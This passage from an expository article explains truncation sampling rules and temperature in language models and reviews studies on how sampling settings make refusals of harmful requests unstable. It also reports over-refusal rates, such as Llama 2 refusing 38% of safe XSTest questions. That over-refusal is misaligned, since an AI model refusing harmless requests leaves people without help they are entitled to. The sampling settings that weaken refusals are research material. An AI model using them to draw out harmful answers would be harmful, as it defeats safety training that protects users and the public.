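# Truncation sampling and refusals in language models

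## How a language model chooses words and refuses requests

Truncation sampling is a family of methods for generating text with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At each step, the model scores every word it might produce next. A truncation rule discards the unlikely candidates, and the software picks at random among the rest. Engineers devised these rules to make the text read better, but the rules also matter for safety. When a chatbot declines to help with a crime, the software picks the words of the refusal in the same way. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of rule affects the reliability of refusals.

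### From prompt to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of many tens of thousands. Software splits the user's request (the prompt) into tokens and feeds them to a neural network. For every token in the vocabulary, the network returns a logit, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. Logits can be negative, and only the differences between them matter.

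The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so every token gets a positive probability and the probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with a vocabulary of only four tokens. The prompt is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

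The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply, or until the reply reaches a length limit. Ordinary generation never revises a token, and every later probability depends on the tokens already in place, so an odd early pick can change the rest of the reply.

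### Picking the next token

The simplest policy is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the example, it would write "all" every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive, and that people mostly prefer text with some variety.

Sampling adds variety. The software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. With a real vocabulary, this creates a problem in the tail, the many thousands of tokens to which the model gives low probability. Each is very unlikely to be drawn, but together they can make up a noticeable share of the probability. If the unsuitable tokens in the tail add up to just 1% at each step, a reply of 128 tokens has about a 72% chance of containing at least one, and the model must continue from it.

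Temperature, written *T*, is the most common adjustment. It divides every logit before the softmax. If *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the token's probability becomes

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the gaps between logits widen and the leading tokens gain; as *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Above 1 the gaps shrink and the probabilities even out. The same four tokens show the effect:

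| Token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

"All" is about thirty times as likely as "that" at *T* = 0.5, but only a little over twice as likely at *T* = 2. Temperature never changes the tokens' ranking by probability or reduces any token's probability to zero, so raising it to add variety also makes the unlikely tokens in the tail more likely.

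A truncation rule removes tokens in the tail by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The remaining tokens are the candidate set for that step. If a rule kept only "all" and "the" at *T* = 1, their probabilities would rise to 0.57 and 0.43, and the other two could not appear. Rules such as top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p differ in how they determine which tokens to keep.

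### Refusals are learned, and then sampled

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in huge quantities of text, mostly from the web. This stage gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of replies, one marked as accepted and one as rejected, and learns to produce the accepted kind. Their example is a question about how to embezzle money. The accepted reply says that embezzlement is a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one starts to explain how.

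Training on such examples changes the model's logits so that, after a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal score far above the tokens that begin an answer. The generation loop has no separate step that checks and blocks requests, though companies often run filter programs alongside the model. A refusal is only a run of probable tokens, and much of the effect of safety training seems to be on the first few, which can be very uniform. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that 87 of its 91 greedy refusals of harmful test prompts opened with "I'm sorry, but I".

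A model that is likely to refuse a request may still answer it. Suppose that after some prompt, replies that decline have 97% of the probability and replies that answer have 3%. Greedy decoding will normally return the same refusal every time, while sampling will return an answer about three times in a hundred.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, without any truncation rule. He ran each prompt at four temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws) at each temperature. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got replies with different labels across the twenty runs. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten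 refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones.

Some of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability was also concentrated in requests where it is less clear whether a model should refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable by his measure, but none of the fifteen requests about self-harm were. The results suggest that one reply per prompt is a poor guide to what a model will do, especially at higher temperatures. With temperature held fixed, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at zero and 13% to 24% at 1.0.

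Replies can vary even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should give the same text every time, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of the prompts at that setting. The labelling also adds noise. In at least nine of Qwen2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero, the judging model had given different labels to exactly the same text.

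### How studies score replies

A typical study needs two sets of prompts. The first contains requests that a model should decline. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 of these, ten for each of 44 topics, because earlier collections had many requests about a few subjects, such as fraud, and few about others, such as self-harm.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of harmful requests but be useless. Researchers therefore use a second set, of harmless requests that look harmful, to measure over-refusal. The usual choice is still *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 handwritten safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe counterparts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions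 and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the problem to oversensitivity to particular words.

Somebody then has to label the replies, usually too many for people to read. The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Xie and colleagues tested this method and a range of alternatives against about 4,400 human labels, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Phrase matching scored 37.3. GPT-4o scored 78.9 with no special training, and a small 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on human labels scored 81.0. Kappa is a stricter standard than the percentage of matching labels, which overstates agreement when most replies are obvious refusals. Larsen's two judging models gave the same label 89.1% of the time, but their kappa was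 only 62.

Phrase matching also becomes less accurate as temperature rises. Howard and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5's replies to harmful prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. Between *T* = 1 and *T* = 2, the share that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. Most of the missing replies were still refusals, but in less usual words such as "I would advise against", so a phrase counter would greatly overstate the drop in refusals. The share of readable replies that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

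Howard and colleagues used the majority vote of three judging models to catch the unusual wordings. The panel matched the majority of three human readers on 45 of 50 replies. In the other five, the panel classified the reply as a refusal but most of the readers did not. The sample is small, but this pattern suggests that the panel is more likely to overcount refusals than to undercount them.

### Why a count of refusals is not enough

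Even a perfect judge of refusals couldn't show whether the remaining replies were usable, because high temperature can make a model produce degenerate text. This text has collapsed into repetition or word salad, so it neither refuses a request nor helps with it. In a pilot run on Llama 3.1 with the model's default truncation rule, Howard and colleagues found that 70.5% of replies were degenerate at *T* = 1.5 and 99.97% at *T* = 2.

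Whether garbled output counts as safe depends on how a study defines refusal. Xie and colleagues count any reply that doesn't give substantial help with the unsafe request as a refusal, even if it is nonsense. By that standard, the garbled Llama would be among the safest models tested. If every reply without a refusal counted as a failure, the same model would appear to have lost its safeguards entirely. Neither result helps someone choose a temperature. Larsen had a milder version of this problem. Compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at his highest temperature, but he warns that this may reflect less coherent replies rather than safer behaviour.

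The remedy is to count refusals, coherent non-refusals and degenerate replies separately, as Howard and colleagues do. Their separate detector for degenerate replies flags text to which a small language model assigns very low probability, text that keeps repeating the same four-word sequences, and text with too few dictionary words. A rise in coherent non-refusals should worry a developer. If refusals fall and degenerate text rises by the same amount, the model has become less useful but no more dangerous.

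A coherent reply that does not refuse is only a warning sign, since it may be harmless. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore reports refusal and harm as separate labels, and notes that a reply can avoid refusing without complying. The distinction matters more as training methods change. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can and penalises unsafe content according to its severity. A model trained this way may answer a doubtful request with general information and leave out the dangerous part. Counting that reply as a lost refusal would make the model look worse, even though it did what its developers intended.

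Research on decoding and safety returns to two questions that depend on these distinctions. The first is whether sampling settings can weaken refusals, so that a model that reliably refuses under greedy decoding gives readable, harmful answers at a higher temperature or under a more permissive truncation rule. The second is whether developers can make safe replies more likely by changing how the software picks tokens, without making the text duller or clumsier or refusing more harmless requests.

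## The truncation rules and what each one keeps

Every truncation rule selects a candidate set *C* and rescales the probabilities inside it:

*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / Σⱼ∈*C* *p*ⱼ for a token in *C*, and 0 for every other token

The rules differ only in how they select *C*. Most of the differences show up in a made-up vocabulary of eight tokens with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.09, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

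### A fixed number or a fixed share

Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used it with *k* = 10 in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* to write stories from short premises. They avoided beam search, which tracks several partial texts at once and returns the most probable, because it gave short, generic stories that repeated phrases from the training data. They also avoided sampling from the whole vocabulary, because it sometimes produced a very unlikely word, and training had not prepared the model to continue from such mistakes. Drawing from the ten most likely words kept some variety and lowered the risk of a stray word.

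With *k* = 3, the example keeps the tokens at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19.

The weakness of top-k is that *k* is fixed while the number of sensible continuations varies from step to step. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) pointed out that some contexts allow tens or hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two. A small *k* makes the text bland in open contexts, while a large *k* admits unsuitable words in narrow ones, and rescaling then raises the probability of those words above what the model assigned.

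Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p, as the remedy. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share *s* (the "p" in the name):

Σᵢ∈*C* *p*ᵢ ≥ *s*

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes the incoherent text sampled from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to the tail of the distribution, the many tokens that each have a low probability. When GPT-2 continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while unrestricted sampling produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle and television reporters. Most of the probability at any step lay in a "nucleus" of between one and about a thousand tokens, so the paper proposed varying the number of tokens kept according to the distribution.

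In the example, the running totals are 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94. With *s* = 0.9, the rule keeps five tokens, because the first four add up to only 0.89.

Whether top-p keeps a token depends on the total probability of the tokens ranked above it, and hardly at all on the token's own probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives an example. When a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only "Trump" and excludes every other Donald. The second-ranked token would be removed even if its probability were almost 4%, which is about two thousand times the average in a vocabulary of 50,000.

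### Keeping tokens that are about as surprising as expected

Top-k and top-p are both based on the assumption that more probable tokens are better. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) questioned this in *Locally Typical Sampling*. They start from information content, −ln *p*, which is low for a predictable word and high for a surprising one. Research on human language suggests that speakers avoid both extremes, because predictable words carry little information and very surprising ones may be misunderstood.

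The most probable outcome can be unrepresentative. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has only about 60. Meister and colleagues argue that text made only of the most likely words is unusual in the same way, which would explain why it reads as dull.

Their rule, locally typical sampling, first computes the average information content at the current step. This average is the entropy of the distribution:

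*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

It then ranks tokens by how far their own information content is from *H*, and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen mass τ. In the example *H* is 1.59, which gives these distances:

| Token | Probability | Information content | Distance from *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 2nd | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| 3rd | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
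| 4th | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.81 |
| 5th | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| 6th | 0.03 | 3.51 | 1.91 |
| 7th | 0.02 | 3.91 | 2.32 |
| 8th | 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.01 |

The second token is closest. With τ = 0.2, its probability of 0.25 reaches the target, so the rule keeps only that token. The most likely token is too predictable to be included unless τ is above 0.40. With τ = 0.9, the rule keeps the same five tokens as top-p.

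Locally typical sampling can drop the most likely token, a known flaw that Hewitt and colleagues criticise. None of the other rules described here can do this. It happens only when the distribution is fairly spread out. When one token has nearly all the probability, its information content and the distribution's entropy are both close to zero, so the rule keeps it.

Meister and colleagues used typical sampling at 0.2 for story writing. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports through five open models and counted how often a rule would have removed the token that the writer used next. Typical sampling removed 54.9% of these tokens at 0.2 and 8.8% at 0.9. Top-p at 0.9 also removed 8.8%.

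### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

The arguments for these three rules are mostly practical. Hewitt and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the tail is unreliable.

During training, a language model incurs a loss of −ln *p* for each token in the text, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. The loss grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a model that gave a token zero probability would incur an infinite loss if that token ever appeared. The safer approach, which statisticians call smoothing, is to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability, including tokens that make no sense in the context.

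Hewitt and colleagues write the model's distribution *P* as a mixture:

*P* = λ*P*\* + (1 − λ)*Q*

*P*\* is the true distribution of the language, *Q* is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Smoothing is useful for scoring existing text but harmful in generation, because some draws will come from *Q*. On this view, truncation is "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the tokens to which *P*\* gives some probability and remove those present only because of *Q*.

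The damage from smoothing is easy to see in a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting phrases in a body of text. Without smoothing, its output is coherent over short stretches. With uniform smoothing, the output becomes gibberish once the model draws a word that never followed the previous four. The new four-word history has no counts, so the model picks the next word uniformly at random.

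In this mixture, if smoothing makes up at most a fifth of the distribution and *Q* is uniform over 50,000 tokens, smoothing can give each token at most 0.2 / 50,000, or four in a million. Any token well above that level must have some true probability, so a rule should not remove it. Top-p removes such tokens in the "Donald" case.

A fixed floor, under which the rule keeps every token with a probability above some small ε, would respect the principle. Hewitt and colleagues call this epsilon sampling and note where it fails. After the single word "The", thousands of continuations are plausible and most have tiny probabilities, so a fixed floor cuts far too many. Their main proposal, eta sampling, lowers the floor when the distribution is spread out:

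*C* = {*i* : *p*ᵢ > η}, where η = min(ε, α·exp(−*H*))

The term exp(−*H*) is the probability that each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. The rule sets α to the square root of ε, with a suggested ε of about 0.0009, so the entropy term sets the floor once the distribution is as spread out as 33 equally likely tokens. The rule suits large vocabularies. In the eight-token example, the floor would be 0.0009 and every token would pass.

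Garcés Arias and colleagues found that eta sampling at this setting removed 5.3% of the tokens human writers had chosen, while top-p at 0.9 removed 8.8%, although the two methods kept about the same number of candidate tokens on average. Top-k with *k* = 10 removed 18.8%. These results support Hewitt and colleagues' claim that top-p cuts words it should keep, but keeping more of the words humans chose does not by itself make generated text better.

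The entropy term has a weaker justification. It relies on the assumption that a model estimates spread-out distributions better than concentrated ones, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably the most tenuous part of their argument. They defend it by saying that a model spreads its probability widely after words such as "The" because it has seen many examples of what can follow. Raising the temperature undermines that defence because it increases the entropy of every distribution without adding any evidence, so the floor can fall for no good reason.

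Later work has supported and revised the theory. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. They also showed how to use a known source of error in the softmax step to identify some valid tokens without a threshold. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, agreed that the distribution is a mixture but disputed the shape of *Q*. In the model they examined, the logits of most tokens followed a bell curve. The softmax turns this curve into a skewed distribution that gives some useless tokens far more probability than others, so the smoothing is not close to uniform.

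### Cutoffs measured from the likeliest token

Min-p also sets a floor, as a fraction *m* of the highest probability at the current step:

*C* = {*i* : *p*ᵢ ≥ *m* · *p*max}

A hobbyist developer known as kalomaze wrote the rule as an alternative to top-p for llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, with a default *m* of 0.05. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) later described and tested it in *Turning Up the Heat*. They note that contrastive decoding already included the same cutoff, and they recommend an *m* of 0.05 to 0.1 for most purposes.

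In the example, *m* = 0.2 gives a cutoff of 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. The rule keeps four tokens and drops the one at 0.05, which top-p had kept because the first four added up to only 0.89.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted min-p to allow high temperatures, for variety, without producing nonsense. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows stops just before naming what is refracted, reflected and dispersed. At *T* = 1 the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At *T* = 3, "light" falls to 34.4%, while "water", "moisture" and the word "a" rise to about 3% each. Top-p keeps all of these words, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". In another example, a fantasy battle scene, the probability is spread more evenly across possible next words, and min-p keeps a range of verbs, much as top-p does.

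Whether min-p improves text is disputed. Its main theoretical weakness, pointed out in *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025), is that it bases the cutoff on a single probability, the highest. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.40 and twelve others have 0.05 each. With *m* = 0.2 the cutoff is again 0.08, so the rule removes all twelve and leaves the top token with a probability of 1, even though the twelve had a combined probability of 0.60.

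Tang and colleagues make a related criticism in terms of logits. A token passes min-p if its logit is no more than ln(1/*m*) below the highest logit. That distance is the same at every step, whatever the other logits look like, so they call min-p a static cut. Their own rule, top-nσ, ties the distance to the spread of the logits:

*C* = {*i* : *u*ᵢ ≥ *M* − *n*σ}

Here *M* is the highest logit, σ is the standard deviation of all the logits in the vocabulary, and *n* is a setting, normally 1. Top-nσ was designed for reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems, where developers tend to use greedy decoding because sampling introduces errors. Tang and colleagues plotted the logits of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and saw two groups of tokens. Most were useless tokens whose logits formed a bell-shaped mass, while a few with much higher logits held nearly all the probability. The highest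 logit was usually more than ten standard deviations above the mean. Top-nσ is meant to place the cutoff between the two groups.

The natural logarithms of the example's probabilities can serve as logits, because only the differences between logits matter. They are −0.92, −1.39, −1.90, −2.41, −3.00, −3.51, −3.91 and −4.61, with a standard deviation of 1.20. The cutoff is −0.92 − 1.20 = −2.11, so the rule keeps three tokens. At this step it matches min-p with *m* = exp(−1.20) = 0.30.

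A drawback is that tokens with almost no chance of being selected still affect σ, and so the cutoff. Adding a ninth token to the example, with a probability of one in ten million, raises σ to 4.36 because the token's logit is so low, and the rule then keeps all eight original tokens. No single token has that much influence in a real vocabulary, where σ is calculated from tens of thousands of logits. The cutoff still depends on the spread of the tail, which may vary between models for reasons unrelated to which words make sense. The user must also choose *n*. Tang and colleagues advise staying above 0.5 and derive an upper limit of about 3.46 from a simplified model of the logits.

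### A cutoff with no setting

*k*, *s*, τ, ε, *m* and *n* all need a value, and the best value can depend on the task and the temperature. Tan and colleagues wanted a rule with nothing to tune. Their p-less sampling computes its cutoff from the whole distribution:

*C* = {*i* : *p*ᵢ ≥ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ²}

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. Tan and colleagues treat one draw as the sampled token and the other as the correct next token. If the model's probabilities are right, the sum is the chance that the sampled token is correct, and they keep only tokens whose probability is at least that high. At least one token always passes, because the cutoff can't exceed the highest probability (Σ*p*² ≤ *p*max·Σ*p* = *p*max).

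For the example, the sum is 0.1600 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0081 + 0.0025 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.257. Only the first token passes, since the second narrowly misses at 0.25. The draw is therefore greedy, even though the model put 60% of the probability on other tokens.

This strictness is the rule's main flaw. The p-less cutoff equals exp(−*H*₂), where *H*₂ is the collision entropy, a variant of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to the most probable tokens. This cutoff is always at least as high as exp(−*H*), which is 0.203 in the example. Eta sampling's cutoff is much lower because it multiplies exp(−*H*) by about 0.03. As a result, p-less sampling is close to greedy decoding and eta sampling is close to no truncation, even though the two rules have a similar theoretical basis.

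P-less has no setting for the user to loosen, but Tan and colleagues offer a more permissive variant that subtracts (1 − Σ*p*²) / (|*V*| − 1) from the cutoff, where |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With eight tokens, this lowers the cutoff to 0.151 and admits the second token. The same sum of squares with 50,000 tokens would lower it by only 0.000015, so the variant will rarely differ from the original unless the distribution is almost flat.

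### How temperature changes the candidate sets

All the results so far are for *T* = 1. At *T* = 2, the eight probabilities become 0.257, 0.203, 0.158, 0.122, 0.091, 0.070, 0.058 and 0.041. If the software applies the temperature before the truncation rule, most of the candidate sets change:

| Rule and setting | Kept at *T* = 1 | Kept at *T* = 2 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 3 | 3 | 3 | The ranking stays the same |
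| Top-p, 0.9 | 5 | 6 | The first five tokens now add up to only 0.83 |
| Typical, 0.2 | 1 (the 2nd) | 2 (the 3rd and 4th) | The entropy rises from 1.59 to 1.92 |
| Min-p, 0.2 | 4 | 7 | The cutoff falls from 0.080 to 0.051 |
| Top-nσ, *n* = 1 | 3 | 3 | The standard deviation shrinks along with the gaps |
| P-less | 1 | 2 | The cutoff falls from 0.257 to 0.166 |

Tang and colleagues prove that the top-nσ set is the same at every temperature. Dividing all the logits by *T* also divides *M* and σ by *T*, so the condition becomes *u*ᵢ/*T* ≥ *M*/*T* − *n*σ/*T*. Multiplying through by *T* gives back the original condition. Temperature therefore changes only how probability is shared among the tokens the rule keeps.

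For min-p, a short derivation shows exactly how the set grows. Since exp(*u*/*T*) is exp(*u*) raised to the power 1/*T*, the probability of token *i* at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*), where *p*ᵢ is its probability at *T* = 1. The scaling factor is the same for every token and cancels when two probabilities are compared. A token therefore passes when

(*p*ᵢ / *p*max)^(1/*T*) ≥ *m*

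Raising both sides to the power *T* gives

*p*ᵢ ≥ *m*^*T* · *p*max

At *T* = 2, a setting of 0.2 works like a setting of 0.04 on the original probabilities. The cutoff is 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016, and the seventh token is the last to pass it. A setting of 0.1 keeps tokens with at least 10% of the top token's original probability at *T* = 1, 1% at *T* = 2 and 0.1% at *T* = 3.

Min-p 0.1 is therefore a much more permissive rule at high temperature. To keep the original 10% cutoff at *T* = 3, the user would have to set *m* to about 0.46, the cube root of 0.1. This fits the advice of Nguyen and colleagues, who suggest values of 0.5 to 0.7 or more for very high temperatures, usually with some loss of variety. Below *T* = 1, the rule becomes stricter. At *T* = 0.5, min-p 0.2 keeps only two of the eight tokens.

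Min-p looks looser than top-p at high temperature in the table because the example has only eight tokens. Suppose instead that those eight share 99% of the probability and another 50,000 tokens split the last 1% equally, giving each of the 50,000 a one-in-five-million chance. At *T* = 1, the three rules whose kept sets grow steadily keep the same number of tokens as before: five for top-p, four for min-p and one for p-less.

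At *T* = 2, each tail token's probability is proportional to the square root of its probability at *T* = 1, and the tail as a whole now has about 90% of the probability. Top-p must keep more than 44,000 tail tokens to reach its threshold of 0.9. Min-p still keeps seven tokens and p-less keeps eight, because both compare each token with a cutoff that depends mainly on the leading tokens, and every tail token is far below it. These numbers are invented, but *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar step, at which the number of tokens kept rose from 4 to 51,845 under top-p and from 4 to 8 under min-p.

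### Temperature first or truncation first

These sets grow with temperature only if the software applies the temperature before truncating, as in the table. Software can also truncate the original distribution first and then apply the temperature to the remaining tokens. In that order, every rule keeps its *T* = 1 set at all temperatures, so min-p at 0.2 keeps four of the eight tokens at *T* = 2 instead of seven. Many users never see which order their software uses.

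The same settings can give quite different draws depending on whether temperature or truncation is applied first. Under min-p at 0.2 and *T* = 2, the fifth, sixth and seventh tokens together have a 23% chance of selection if temperature comes first and no chance if truncation does.

Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, the main programs for running open models on servers, apply temperature first, according to Roush and colleagues. The documentation page *Sampling parameters* gives the same order for mistral.rs, another open-source engine: temperature, then top-k, then top-p or min-p. Ewerlof's *Sampling args in llama-server* shows that llama.cpp's server program instead applies temperature last by default, after top-nσ, top-k, typical sampling, top-p and min-p. Users can change this order.

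La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, explains that the order of temperature and truncation makes no difference to top-k or top-nσ but does affect top-p and min-p. La Rosa also describes p-less as keeping the same tokens at any temperature, which is true only if truncation comes first. If temperature comes first, the p-less set grows, as the example shows.

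The order also makes no difference at *T* = 1, where temperature does nothing. Below 1, applying temperature first makes truncation stricter. At *T* = 0.5, top-p at 0.9 keeps three of the eight tokens if temperature comes first and five if truncation does. The two extra tokens do little harm because the low temperature then makes them much less likely. The order should matter most when the temperature is well above 1.

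The available test results are consistent with this. La Rosa compared the two orders for top-p and min-p on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using seven open models. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The two orders are identical at 1.0, so any difference there must be due to chance, and differences of a few points at 0.7 are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

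Roush and colleagues tested much higher temperatures. They had four models write long texts, and another language model scored the quality from 1 to 10. When they applied temperature before truncation, min-p and p-less scored between 1.1 and 1.2 at *T* = 3. When they fixed the candidate set at *T* = 1 and applied the temperature afterwards, both rules scored between 4.1 and 4.6, about the same as at *T* = 1. This is good evidence that high temperature damages text mainly by letting in new tokens, and much less by evening out the probabilities of tokens that were already acceptable.

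Changing the order helped top-p and top-k less in that test, because truncating first helps only when the candidate set is good to begin with. Top-p's candidate sets already include tail tokens at *T* = 1 when the model is uncertain, and top-k with *k* = 50 keeps about fifty tokens even when only one makes sense.

Combining rules can change which tokens each one keeps, because software usually rescales the probabilities between one rule and the next. On its own, top-p at 0.75 keeps three of the eight tokens. If top-k with *k* = 3 runs first, the probabilities of the three remaining tokens rescale to 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. The first two now add up to 0.81, so top-p removes the third. Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining min-p with other truncation rules because developers have tuned each rule's settings for use alone.

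A rule's name and setting are therefore not enough to reproduce an experiment. "Top-p 0.9 at *T* = 2" could keep five tokens in one program and more than 44,000 in another, for the same model and step of the long-tailed example. Roush and colleagues recommend that published results list the full sampling configuration, including the order of operations, and the number of tokens the rule kept at each step.

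## Whether the choice of rule changes the quality of text

If two truncation rules produce equally good text, a developer can choose between them on safety alone, but if the safer rule makes the text worse, the developer needs to know by how much. Most of the evidence comes from a dispute about min-p and two larger studies that followed it in late 2026.

### The case for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues argue that min-p produces better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperature. Their main tests used Mistral 7B, a small open model, on two sets of questions. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

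| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rules score almost the same at *T* = 0.7 but very differently at *T* = 2. The GPQA scores are less impressive than they look, because each question has four options and guessing alone would give 25%. At *T* = 2, the model kept producing valid answers with min-p but not with top-p, though the scores do not show that those answers drew on any knowledge of science. GSM8K is a better test because the model has to work out a number. On GSM8K, min-p at *T* = 1.5 scored less than half of greedy decoding's 39.4%.

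A stricter min-p setting prevents this loss. With *m* = 0.7, Mistral 7B solved 40.4% of the GSM8K problems even at *T* = 3. By the conversion given earlier, that setting keeps only tokens with at least 34% of the top token's original probability, so the model usually has few tokens to choose from.

For creative writing, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare stories from each rule with stories sampled at *T* = 1 without truncation. Min-p won 52.0% of these comparisons at *T* = 1 and top-p won 50.4%, each with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Min-p's best result was 56.5%, at *T* = 1.5, but repeating that setting with another random seed gave 52.9%. Top-p at 0.9 won only 2% at *T* = 1.5.

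They also asked 54 regular users of AI to read sets of three stories written by Llama 3 70B and score each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity (how different the stories felt from each other). Min-p at 0.05 scored higher on quality than top-p at 0.9, by 8.0 to 7.7 at *T* = 1 and by 7.6 to 7.1 at *T* = 3.

Min-p had a much larger lead in a second comparison with stricter settings, but those settings favored it. Top-p was set to 0.1, which keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has at least 10% of the probability. This is close to greedy decoding, so the three stories were bound to be similar.

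### The reanalysis and the reply

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), who devised none of the rules they compared, reanalyzed the original data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it did not show min-p to be better. They found that the participants had also rated stories sampled without truncation, and that the min-p paper left out these scores, a third of the total.

They also objected that Nguyen and colleagues had pooled all the settings, including the lopsided ones, into a single significance test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests on the looser settings alone, covering three temperatures, two measures (quality and diversity) and two rivals (top-p and no truncation). Min-p did significantly better in five tests at the usual 5% threshold. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to allow for chance results, only its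 advantage in quality over untruncated sampling at *T* = 3 remained significant.

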